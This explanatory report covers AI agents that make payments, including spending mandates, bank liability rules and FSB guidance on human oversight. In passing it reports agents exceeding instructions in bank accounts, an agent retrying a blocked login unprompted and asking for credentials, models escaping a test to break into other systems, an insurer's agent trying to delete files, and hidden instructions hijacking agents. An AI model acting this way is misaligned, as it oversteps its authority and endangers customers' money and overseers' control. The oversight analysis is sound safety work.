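| Proof of the customer's permission | Signed mandates for the goods and the payment | A record that links the agent's action to the customer's authorisation | Records that the agent's provider keeps |
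| Who must enforce the limits | The company holding the card details, the card network if involved, and the shop | The bank can authenticate the customer and refuse the payment | The agent's provider |
| If the customer is absent | The agent signs the final purchase within the customer's limits | Agent Pay allows preset limits, but the customer approved the purchase in the ING test | The provider must keep the agent within what the customer delegated |

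Visa's arrangement resembles one that the SEC rejected for stockbrokers, in which a customer with direct market access ran its own checks. A provider that earns money from each purchase has some reason to interpret the customer's instruction generously. Visa or the bank may well check the payment too, but a bank can't enforce a limit it doesn't know about. In theory, AP2 spreads the checks more widely, but it lets one company take on several or all of the roles.

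In another test, ING, Worldline and Visa combined biometric approval with delayed capture, according to Electronic Payments International. With delayed capture, the bank reserves the money and the shop collects it later, which can leave time to cancel a mistaken payment.

Electronic Payments International reports that in September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International proposed shared principles for identifying agents, though each would still make its own checks. Knowing which agent is paying helps a bank block a faulty one, but the bank can't tell from the agent's identity whether the customer wanted a particular purchase.

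Adoption is at an early stage. In July 2026 Lumar, a software vendor that tracks these protocols, knew of no verified use of AP2 by other companies outside trials.

### Why a £500 limit isn't enough

Suppose the house buyer asks an agent to furnish the new house and limits each payment to £500. The agent can still spend £10,000 in 20 payments, perhaps in a single afternoon. The buyer needs several limits, each preventing spending that the others would allow.

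| Limit added | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| £500 per payment | The agent spends £10,000 in 20 payments, then carries on |
| £2,000 in total | The agent spends £2,000 at a fake shop |
| Three named shops | The agent starts buying again months later, if any of the £2,000 is left |
| Expiry after 14 days | The agent spends £2,000 on the wrong furniture within two weeks |

An AP2 mandate can include all four limits, and a companion mandate for the goods can list acceptable items. The payee list matters because an agent may not recognise a fake shop. The scam-detection service Ask Silver found websites impersonating British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations, according to The Green Sheet. A list that the agent compiled from such recommendations would give little protection, so the buyer should choose the shops or the bank should verify them.

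Someone also has to track total spending against the limit. Dakota, a payments firm, gives each payee a separate budget, so an agent with £2,000 for each of three shops could spend £6,000. To prevent this, the firm requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee. If an agent sends 20 requests at once and the software updates the total only after each payment goes through, all 20 could pass even if together they exceed the limit. The SEC avoided this problem by making brokers count orders as they enter them. If the buyer gives a second agent its own £2,000 mandate, only a limit on the whole account will keep their combined spending to £2,000.

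Limits on amounts help much less when the agent pays for the house itself, because the mandate has to allow £400,000. The only protection against losing all of it is the mandate's restriction on which account the agent can pay. If a forged email puts a thief's account number into the mandate, the agent can pay the thief without breaking any limit. The bank would need to verify the account before the buyer signs the mandate.

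### Approving an amount and a payee that nobody knows yet

When people pay online in the EU or Britain, the law usually requires strong customer authentication, which means they must prove who they are in two ways, such as with their phone and a fingerprint. The bank must also tie the approval to the amount and payee that the customer saw. If a criminal changes £40 to £4,000 or substitutes another account, the approval becomes invalid.

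This fits easily when the agent finds a product and the customer then approves the purchase, as in the ING test, but it fits badly when the customer approves limits on Monday and the agent chooses the shop and the price on Thursday. In the second case, only the agent signs for the exact amount and payee. The customer has signed only the limits, and so hasn't authenticated the payment that leaves the account.

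The law already lets one approval cover several payments. A customer can approve a batch of payments together if the approval covers the total and the named payees. With a subscription, the customer authenticates once and the company collects later payments itself. A mandate for three named shops and a fixed total is fairly close to these arrangements, so banks might be able to adapt them. Adapting them to a mandate that lets the agent pay any shop it finds is much harder.

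Regulators haven't settled how payment rules apply to AI agents. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, asks how fixed requirements in payment law can work for AI systems whose behaviour varies. The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2025), told British regulators that it was unclear how existing principles apply to agents, particularly on liability. Without an accepted way to prove that a customer authorised a payment, shops are likely to use their existing fraud controls, which would block many payments by agents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

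AP2 lets the shop or the company holding the card details decline to rely on the mandate and ask the customer to approve the final purchase instead. This restores the link to an amount and a payee, but the customer has to be available, so it may not work for tickets that sell out in a minute. Weakening this link would be a mistake for large payments, because it protects against a change of payee, which could lose a buyer £400,000 at once.

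### What six banks propose for disputes

ASB Bank of New Zealand, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce* on 22 September 2026. Its five principles are transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability (different companies' systems should work together). The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* describes the principles as a foundation for discussion, with a second paper to follow on how to apply them. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable, according to *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site InfoCom.

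Reuters' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026) reports that the banks worry about agents that ask for customers' card details and type them straight into websites, or that steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. InfoCom adds that an agent might favour products that earn its provider a higher commission. Spending limits wouldn't reveal this, because an £80 purchase falls within a £100 limit even if it is a poor choice.

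In PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the six banks criticise the present dispute system for unclear liability and for processes that "do not involve all relevant parties". A card dispute normally involves the customer's bank and the shop's bank, but not the agent's developer. The banks want all relevant parties to take part, and they want liability to depend on where the risk or error arose. That seems fair in principle, but it would also suit the banks, which could pass more of the losses to AI developers and shops.

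Finding where an error arose can be difficult. Suppose a customer asks for running shoes in a British size 9 and the agent orders an American size 9. The payment is within every limit, and the shop sends what the agent ordered. If the signed mandate specified the British size, the shop's software should have rejected the order. But if the agent wrote the American size into the mandate and the customer signed without noticing, the mandate makes the customer look responsible for the agent's mistake.

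The banks want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). This partly conflicts with their privacy principle that each company should see only the data it needs. Someone who asks an agent to find a gift, a medicine or a divorce lawyer may not want the bank to read the conversation. Perhaps the agent's provider could store the original request and release it only if there is a dispute.

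At present, a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). AP2 would solve only part of this problem. The company holding the card details receives the payment mandate, but the list of goods goes to the shop. AP2 doesn't specify how anyone would retrieve that list for a dispute, or include rules on who should win.

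Retailers are also unsure who would be liable for a disputed purchase by an agent. When the Payments Association, a British trade body, asked 100 senior people at online retailers about a £2,000 purchase, 24% answered that it would depend, according to Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks*. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that banks and other payment firms could face large losses if regulators extended Britain's reimbursement rules for scams to agents, because agents pay so quickly. It suggests that these firms consider sharing the risk with agents' developers by contract.

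American Express has gone further than the six banks by committing to cover erroneous purchases that registered agents make on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. A customer whose agent bought the wrong shoes would probably find this commitment more useful than a principle about where the error arose, since surveys suggest people care a great deal about who guarantees a payment.

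### Only shopping so far

All the live agent payments that Visa, Mastercard and their partner banks have described are for shopping, and none of the schemes handles large transfers like the one for the house. The six banks define agentic commerce as payments from consumers to merchants for goods or services. AP2 began with credit and debit cards, and its developers plan to add bank transfers. Visa's *AI agents and security* describes a hypothetical agent that pays a supplier in France and a subcontractor in Kenya. Few consumers complete even ordinary purchases through agents, according to Payments Dive.

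Starting with card payments limits the harm from an agent's mistakes, because customers can often get their money back through a refund or a chargeback. An agent that could send CHAPS payments might use the same mandate, but a mistaken payment would be final. Successful purchases of T-shirts and concert tickets therefore won't show that a mandate is safe enough for large transfers.

### Does confirming every payment defeat the purpose?

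People who want more automation can object that an agent isn't much use if its owner has to approve everything it buys. This is true for concert tickets, which may be gone before the customer looks at the phone, and for software that makes thousands of tiny payments, since approving a one-penny payment isn't worth the customer's time.

For ordinary shopping, confirming purchases takes little of the time that an agent saves. If an agent makes 40 purchases a month and saves ten minutes of searching on each, it saves the customer nearly seven hours. Confirming each purchase for 20 seconds takes about 13 minutes in total. Many people also seem to want the final say. PYMNTS reports that only 24% of Americans would let an agent shop and pay, and Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* reports that one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. NatWest found that customers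 see the benefit of delegating but don't want to give up control.

Asking customers to confirm every purchase risks approval fatigue, because someone who has approved 39 sensible purchases may not read the fortieth. Suppose 37 of the 40 purchases come to £740 in total and the other three to £760. A customer who confirmed only those three would check just over half the money and have far more reason to read each request carefully. The agent should also have to ask before it pays anyone new, and a limit on total spending would stop it from splitting a large purchase into small ones to avoid asking.

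The objection is very weak for the house purchase. An agent might save the buyer or the solicitor hours of paperwork, while confirming the £400,000 payment would take a few minutes. The confirmation is useful only if the person checks the account number against information the agent didn't supply, for example by calling the seller's solicitor on a number they already had.

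## American banks and customers' AI agents, October to December 2026

A mandate protects a customer only if the bank knows that an agent is paying and what the agent's limits are. In the autumn of 2026, some American customers gave AI agents their online banking passwords instead of using mandates. Meta had launched a personal agent called Muse in September to send emails, book travel and make purchases. According to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026), Muse's own finance feature reads balances and transactions through Plaid. An agent with the customer's password can do almost anything the customer can do online, including sending money to someone else.

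On 22 October the news site Axios reported that banks were finding AI agents inside customers' accounts, and that some seemed to be exceeding their instructions. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reported that a few had also contacted the banks' call centres. There were no confirmed reports of customers losing money, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. The numbers also seem small. Rick Wurster, chief executive of the stockbroker Charles Schwab, put blocked attempts by the major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week.

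### What each bank blocks and permits

Some banks keep agents out, some let them in at the customer's risk, and several try to do both.

| Bank | Blocks | Permits | Places at the customer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents that log in with a customer's password or pay with its credit cards | Reading some data through approved connections | Whatever an agent does with the password |
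| Citigroup | Agents that log in or make transactions | Reading limited data through some approved providers | An agent's mistakes, and misuse of a password that leaks from it |
| Charles Schwab | Agents that log in for a client | Reading balances, through connections it is still building | Its October statements dealt with blocking, not liability |
| Wells Fargo | No general ban, but it may block any tool | Using an agent | Every transaction the agent starts |
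| Bank of America | Agents' access to deposits, for now | No payments by agents until it has settled who is liable | Anything that results from sharing a password |
| PNC, from 19 December | Transactions by agents, unless the bank specifically permits them | Sharing data without a password | The actions of agents that customers let in |

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, announced on 13 October that the bank was blocking outside AI agents from customer accounts. He warned of rogue agents, saying "it could be thousands of them", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that an agent can still read a balance through a company such as Plaid but can't pay a bill, and that the bank has no timeline for allowing more. The Straits Times' *OCBC blocks AI agents like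 Muse from transacting on users’ behalf* reports a block on credit card purchases.

Dimon also said that customers who use outside agents should understand that "there's a liability transfer". The March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for anything an agent did with their password, even if it misread their instructions or exceeded its authority. The newer version also prohibits outside services from using the password.

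Reports differ on when the newer version of JPMorgan's terms takes effect. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (More) gives 27 October, while National Law Review (2026) gives 1 January 2027. Perhaps JPMorgan published the text in October and gave existing customers until January, since it promises advance notice of most changes that would hurt them. The date would hardly matter to a customer whose agent made a mistake in November, because the March terms already made the customer responsible.

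Citigroup added its terms on agents in November. According to More, the bank can treat an agent's actions as authorised even if the agent misunderstood the customer, or if the password leaks from the agent to somebody else. The terms don't apply to Citigroup's own AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

Wells Fargo is the exception among these banks. Its own summary contains no ban on customers giving AI tools their passwords, although WPXI's *PNC moves to bar third-party AI agents from transacting on customer accounts* (2026) lists it with banks that have one. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that from 24 November the bank may treat requests from an agent as if they came directly from the customer. This extends an older rule about people in Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), the version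 in force from May, which already made customers responsible for unwanted transactions by anyone they had appointed to use the account.

Bank of America tells customers never to share a password with an AI agent and to change any password they have already shared. The bank also believes that a person should approve money leaving an account, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). EURweb reports that PNC lets agents make transactions if the bank specifically permits them, which resembles a ban with exceptions. PNC customers have had a safer way to share data since the bank agreed to let apps connect through Plaid without a password (PNC, 2024).

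### Why an agent with a password looks like its owner

If a customer gives an AI agent their password and any one-time code the bank requires, the bank's records show an ordinary login by the customer. National Law Review points out that the agent then has all of the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and that there is no separate record of what it did. A law firm's cashier, by contrast, normally has a personal login that can have its own limits.

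Banks can sometimes guess that software is using an account, much as fraud systems detect when a thief types differently from the owner. An industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions made by AI agents, according to Gulf News, but banks cannot count the agents they fail to detect. When The Straits Times told Muse to access a customer's existing account at OCBC, a Singapore bank that blocks agents, Muse reached an "access denied" page. It kept trying without being told to, reached the login page and asked the journalist for her details.

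Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that a senior bank official told Axios it is also difficult to know whether an agent is following orders, even when the bank recognises it.

If a customer asks an agent to pay $20,000 to Hill Kitchens and the agent pays Hall Kitchens, a different company, the bank's records show the correct password, the amount and the account that received the money. Those records would look the same if the customer had typed the wrong name, if a criminal had tricked the agent, or if the customer had never used an agent and was lying. The customer's request and the agent's record of its steps could show which of these happened, but the company that runs the agent usually holds them.

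Showing that an agent no longer had permission can be just as hard. Wells Fargo requires customers to keep proof that they withdrew permission, because they can do so outside the bank's systems, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish article that relays American reporting. JPMorgan's March terms already included such a requirement, though the trade newspaper American Banker thought Wells Fargo was the first bank to impose one. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that the agent received an order to stop but carried on anyway. Changing the password avoids this problem because it works even if the agent ignores the order, and the bank has its own record of the change.

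### Who pays for a $20,000 mistake

The answer depends on how the agent paid Hall Kitchens, because American law has separate rules for ordinary electronic transfers, credit cards and wires.

If the agent made an ordinary transfer from the customer's bank account, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E limit what the customer can lose if the transfer was unauthorised. A customer who reports a stolen password within two business days loses at most $50, and one who reports it later usually loses at most $500. The limit does not cover transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the theft.

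These limits don't normally apply if the customer gave the password to whoever made the transfer. According to the lawyers' summary on Mondaq, the law presumes such a payment is authorised, even if the agent did something the customer never intended. The customer would lose the $20,000. But if the customer had told the bank on Monday that the agent no longer had permission, and the agent paid on Tuesday, the bank would have to refund all of it.

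This question is still open to argument, although Mondaq calls it largely settled. The exception in Regulation E concerns a "person" to whom the customer gave the password, a term that includes companies but doesn't obviously include software. A Muse user has arguably given the password to Meta, but someone who runs an agent on a home computer may have given it to nobody. In that case, the bank could reply that the customer made the payment personally, using the agent as a tool. National Law Review reports that regulators have indicated the law on authorisation may need clarifying.

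Regulation Z limits a credit card customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50. A payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority can exist when the customer's behaviour makes it reasonable to think the agent is allowed to pay, and giving an agent the card details probably meets this test. But the customer may still dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If the customer refuses the kitchen from Hall Kitchens, the card company may have to return the $20,000 and recover it from the seller. The dispute will probably fail if the customer lets the fitters install the kitchen.

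Wires are the nearest American equivalent of CHAPS payments. They come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that all 50 states have adopted in much the same form. The bank and the customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss, even if nobody authorised the payment. Customers are exempt if they can prove that the order didn't come from anyone they had trusted with their payments, or from anyone who gained access through the customer, but a customer who gave an AI agent the password can't prove this.

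| How the $20,000 left | The customer gave the agent access | The customer had already told the bank to stop the agent | A thief stole the password or card details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transfer (Regulation E) | Customer probably loses $20,000 | Bank refunds $20,000 | Customer loses at most $50 after a prompt report |
| Credit card (Regulation Z) | Customer probably owes $20,000, unless a dispute over the goods moves the loss to the seller | Customer probably owes nothing | Customer owes at most $50 |
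| Wire (Article 4A) | Customer probably loses $20,000 | Bank probably bears the loss | Customer may lose $20,000 if the bank followed the procedure |

Wires, which people commonly use for their largest payments, have the weakest protection. The customer could still ask Hall Kitchens to return the money, or make a claim against the agent's provider. Cybernews reports that Meta offers Muse users free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss and some other problems. Even if this covered a misdirected bank payment, the customer would be $19,000 short.

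### What the banks' terms can't take away

A bank can't use its terms to remove the protection in Regulation E, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act invalidates any agreement in which a consumer gives up rights under it. A contract can't raise the limits on a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer, even if the customer was careless. In court, the bank must prove that a transfer was authorised.

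Citigroup's term on leaked passwords therefore looks doubtful for ordinary transfers. Suppose a thief hacks the company that runs the agent, steals the customer's password and transfers $20,000 out of the account. The customer gave the password to the company but not to the thief, so Regulation E would probably limit the customer's loss to $50 if they reported it promptly. Under Citigroup's term, the customer could lose the whole $20,000. But the bank's right not to investigate is "subject to applicable law", according to More, and a court would probably apply the $50 limit.

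Requiring proof that a customer withdrew the agent's permission raises a similar problem, because Regulation E requires the customer only to notify the bank. A bank that received this notice but refused a refund because the customer had no record of telling the agent to stop would be demanding more than the law requires. JPMorgan's terms also remove any obligation to check an agent's authority before acting on its instructions, but they can't remove the bank's separate duty to investigate, normally within ten business days, when a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer.

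Article 4A protects customers less, but a bank can't contract out of its main protections either. A bank must refund an unauthorised wire if it didn't follow a reasonable security procedure.

JPMorgan limits its liability only "to the fullest extent permitted by law", and Wells Fargo's May agreement has a similar qualification. A customer who has just lost $20,000 may miss those words, which a lawyer would notice at once, and read only that customers are responsible for everything the agent does. That customer may then never make a claim that the bank would have had to pay.

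### Security or cheap deposits?

The banks' security argument is strong. Criminals can hide instructions in material that an agent reads, and an agent that follows them could empty the customer's account. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, considers agents' resistance to such attacks "not nearly good enough", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Danny Lohrfink, cofounder of Wealth.com, says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that there is "no undo button on a wire transfer". A weakness in one popular agent could also affect thousands of customers at several banks on the same day.

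This argument supports blocking agents better than it supports the new terms on liability. Blocking an agent keeps the customer's money in the account, whereas the terms only determine who bears a loss. A bank that bore some of the losses would have more reason to get better at detecting agents.

Lohrfink also gives a less flattering explanation, that banks profit when customers don't bother to move their money. American checking accounts (current accounts in Britain) pay about 0.1% interest on average, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. A balance of $20,000 earns about $20 a year in a checking account and would earn $660 at 3.3%. Most people put off such a transfer, but an agent could make it automatically every payday.

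Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that customers' AI agents could take away much of the cheap money that banks lend out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings, according to The Paypers. Bank shares came under pressure from investors worried about this when Muse topped the app charts. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's spending and moves money to earn more interest. The bank clearly accepts letting its own software move customers' money, though it can test and supervise Smart Cash in ways that it can't with Muse.

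The fear of losing deposits doesn't easily explain why banks block agents, because Wells Fargo is one of the three banks with the most to lose and hasn't banned them. Most banks that block agents from making transfers still let them read accounts. An agent can therefore tell a customer about a better rate, and the customer can make the transfer in a few minutes, so blocking only slows the loss of deposits.

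Security is probably reason enough for banks to refuse AI agents that log in with a customer's password, but the fear of losing deposits may have more influence on how quickly banks offer a safer way to connect. If a bank won't let an agent move money to the customer's own verified account at another bank, it is probably protecting its deposits, because such a transfer carries much less risk of theft than a payment to a stranger.

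### What Meta and others propose

Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could keep helping people with their finances if more banks blocked it. It pointed instead to Poppy, a standard it is developing with the customer service company Sierra. Poppy would let an agent identify itself and obtain the customer's permission, which would help a bank tell Muse from the customer. The bank would still need a mandate to know what the customer had asked Muse to do.

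The technology investor David Sacks defends the customers in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026). He argues that sharing a password may break a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack, and that banks should support agents that people direct. He cites American Express, whose customers can connect their accounts to Muse and limit or withdraw its access. But he also calls read-only access a sensible interim step and wants caution in letting agents move money, so he is closer to the banks' position than his criticism suggests.

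The German investment platform Scalable Capital has tried something in between. Since August, its customers have been able to place trades through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but they must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. Customers can still lose money on a mistaken trade, but an assistant can't transfer their money to a thief.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns on digital rights, told Mother Jones in July that "very few deployers of AI know how to test that AI well". She was talking about AI companies in general, before the banks wrote their new terms. If she is right, the terms put the risk on customers, who are even less able to test Muse than the banks are.

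### Congress and the open banking rule

At Rebekah Jurata's confirmation hearing for assistant Treasury secretary in November 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked her who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer from a consumer's account. She called the question "incredibly timely" but did not answer it, because the technology is still developing and many questions remain open, according to FedScoop. Gallego then asked about agents causing a sudden bank run by moving deposits. Jurata promised only to coordinate with other regulators if confirmed.

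Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been more definite in September, when he told a House committee that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate". On that view, Meta might owe the customer $20,000 if Muse confused Hill Kitchens with Hall Kitchens, but neither Regulation E nor the banks' terms give the customer a claim against Meta.

The rules on how agents may read accounts are unsettled. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an open banking rule that would have made banks share a customer's data, without charge, with companies the customer had authorised. The rule was meant to stop companies from having to log in with customers' passwords. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule, so the largest banks' deadline of 1 April 2026 passed without effect.

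The CFPB is rewriting the rule. It sent a new proposal for White House review in August 2026 but had not published a final rule by early November, according to National Law Review. The open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative, which could decide whether an AI agent qualifies. JPMorganChase already charges under the agreement it and Plaid announced in September 2025. Fees could make banks more willing to give agents a secure connection, but they could also make it cheaper for a small developer to ask for customers' passwords instead. The rule concerns data, so a final version wouldn't require banks to let agents send money.

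### Limits on the banks' own agents

All the major American banks use AI agents themselves, including for payments and wealth management. Several tightened their controls after July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into other organisations' systems. No bank was affected. The details come from unnamed banking and industry sources in the Hindustan Times, so it is unclear how many banks have adopted each measure.

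An agent at one of these banks gets its own credentials, as an employee would, and can reach only the systems it needs. The bank limits how long the agent can work and how much it can do. The bank also keeps passwords and activity records out of the agent's reach, so a faulty agent can't alter the evidence. The records show which systems the agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it. A bank with such records could quickly find out why $20,000 had gone to Hall Kitchens, but it has no comparable records for a customer's agent that logs in with a password.

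Banks are studying how to detect an internal AI agent that starts using an employee's credentials and may be mistaken for that employee. They are also reviewing kill switches that would disconnect the agent and identify any processes it had started. If a bank turns off an agent that reviews suspicious payments, another reviewer has to take over at once, or the bank must either delay payments or release them unchecked. Banks are therefore testing backup processes for fraud detection and lending.

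In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published its first framework for examining how banks use AI. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), controls should be stronger where the possible consequences are more serious. The framework mostly describes what banks could do and creates no new requirements, so each bank decides when its own agents need a person's approval.

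## The Financial Stability Board's 2026 guidance: when an AI agent must ask a person

American supervisors leave each bank to decide when its AI agents need a person's approval, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) offers banks everywhere some help in deciding. The G20 governments set up the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from 24 countries and the European Union. It also consults about 70 other jurisdictions, according to *FSB consults on sound AI practices for financial firms* (Bacudo, 2026).

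The FSB can't fine a bank or write law. Under its charter, its decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations". In its June 2026 draft, the FSB described its 12 practices on AI as a menu for firms to choose from, and added that following them doesn't exempt a firm from local law.

Banks still take the guidance seriously because bank supervisors write it. Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) led the work on AI, and Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve chairs the committee responsible for it. Even if supervisors can't punish a bank for ignoring the guidance, they can ask it why it did. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the practices will influence how supervisors treat banks.

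### What changed between June and October

More than 120 organisations and individuals commented on the draft, according to the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026). They included JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, along with many trade associations and AI companies. Very few mainly represented customers. The FSB published the final text on 15 October.

| | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
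| When an agent must ask | Approval for high-risk actions, for example transactions above a certain value | Clear triggers based on risk |
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight suited to the risk | More intensive human oversight "will be critical" |
| How to think of agents | As "synthetic employees" | As systems that don't reason like people |
| Legal force | None | None |

According to CNA, the FSB strengthened its advice on agents because of the comments it received, firms' growing interest in agents and the particular risks agents bring. One case study in the final report concerns a large life insurer. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), people could manipulate the insurer's agents during testing into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

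The change from a value threshold to risk-based triggers is smaller than it looks. A value threshold is a risk-based trigger, and the draft already mentioned other reasons for an agent to stop, such as a step outside the task a person had given it. But a bank that read the draft quickly could have set one limit in pounds and assumed that was enough, which is harder to defend under the final text.

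Dropping the "synthetic employees" comparison matters more. Banks give a new cashier a low payment limit and raise it after a year of good work, which is reasonable because the cashier is still the same person. An agent's actions and capabilities, however, can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to the final report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). If a bank replaces the agent's underlying model, a year of correct payments is much weaker evidence that future payments will be correct. The bank should probably lower the agent's limit again until it has tested the new version.

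Agents may also interpret a goal in a way no employee would. If a manager says "clear all the overdue invoices today", a cashier would normally question an invoice that looked like a duplicate, but an agent might pay it anyway because that clears the list.

### The practice on human oversight

Under the tenth practice, firms should have "appropriate and effective" human oversight that suits the importance, risk, autonomy and complexity of each use of AI, and how well people can explain its results. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the final text keeps these criteria. The FSB's draft listed six common forms of oversight, which might look like this for an agent that pays a firm's bills.

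| Form | What it could mean for a payment agent |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | An employee approves every payment |
| AI in the loop | Software looks for unusual payments, and an employee deals with its alerts |
| Human on the loop | The agent pays by itself, and an employee steps in when the agent is unsure |
| Human in command | A manager decides which accounts the agent can use and how much it can spend |
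| Kill switch | An employee stops the agent, or makes it ask before every payment |
| Contestability | A customer or supplier can challenge what the agent did |

A firm can combine these safeguards, and for large payments it would need to. A manager's limits don't stop a bad payment that falls within them, and contestability helps only after the money has gone. The FSB's kill switch can return an agent to a lower level of autonomy instead of shutting everything off, so a bank wouldn't have to choose between trusting a faulty agent and stopping all payments.

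Under the draft, oversight is meaningful only if the people doing it have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Incentive is the easiest to forget. If a bank judges its reviewers by how many payments they clear in an hour, a reviewer who stops to telephone a supplier looks slow. The FSB therefore suggested measuring the quality of reviewers' decisions. It also wanted firms to have systems monitored by staff who didn't build them, and to record who is responsible at each stage.

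The draft included further measures for agents. Firms should give each agent its own identifier so that its actions can be traced. They should record the main steps an agent takes and watch for signs that it is using data or tools its task doesn't require. They should also study reviewers who never overrule an agent and those who constantly do, since the latter suggests that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

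The most useful suggestion for large payments is that an agent shouldn't have direct access to the payment system. If the agent can only prepare a payment, and separate software or a person must send it, a manipulated agent can't skip the approval step. Relying on the agent to notice when it should ask permission is a much weaker safeguard, since an agent may exceed its permissions without asking, as the life insurer's agents did.

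### What the industry objected to

Most of the objections came from firms that broadly liked the draft. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Institute of International Finance, which represents large financial firms worldwide, called the draft's account of benefits and risks fair and balanced. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents banks and securities firms in Europe, Asia and the United States, gave the most detailed criticism of the oversight practice.

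GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to avoid wording that might require human oversight in every case. It argued that automated controls, alerts and independent tests may work as well as a person for low-risk uses and internal office tools, and may last longer than manual checks that add nothing. It also wanted supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works in practice rather than whether a review step formally exists.

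The second point is right, and Citigroup's three approvers on the Revlon payment are the best evidence for it. The first is also reasonable, since a person doesn't need to approve an agent's summary of a meeting, but it has little bearing on large payments because GFMA was talking about low-risk uses.

GFMA's other main worry was that supervisors would turn optional examples into requirements. UK Finance shared this concern and asked the FSB to clarify that "synthetic employees" and the security tools named in the draft were only illustrations. GFMA wanted the FSB to remove the phrase "synthetic employees", and the FSB did.

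GFMA's claim that firms are best placed to decide which uses of AI are "material" is harder to accept. The FSB uses that word to determine how much oversight a system needs, but the draft didn't define it. Firms know their own systems best, but they naturally measure what matters to them, and a £20,000 mistake that falls on a customer may hardly register in a large bank's accounts.

GFMA also pointed out that approving an agent before launch isn't enough, since what the agent can do may change afterwards. It asked for more on monitoring agents while they run.

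### Working out a trigger

The FSB doesn't supply a formula for when an agent should ask, but a simple one follows from what review is for. Approval is worth its cost when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than the cost of the review:

error probability × unrecoverable loss × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of review

Take an agent that gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and a reviewer who catches half of its errors. Each review takes ten minutes of an employee's time at £30 an hour, or £5. If a mistaken payment can't be recovered at all, the break-even point is:

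£5 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5) = £10,000

Reviewing a £4,000 payment would cost £5 and prevent an expected loss of £2. Reviewing the £400,000 house payment would also cost £5 but prevent an expected loss of £200. All these inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on how good the reviewer is.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Review pays above | Expected loss left on a £400,000 payment after review |
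|---|---|---|
| 90% | £5,556 | £40 |
| 50% | £10,000 | £200 |
| 25% | £20,000 | £300 |
| 10% | £50,000 | £360 |
| 5% | £100,000 | £380 |

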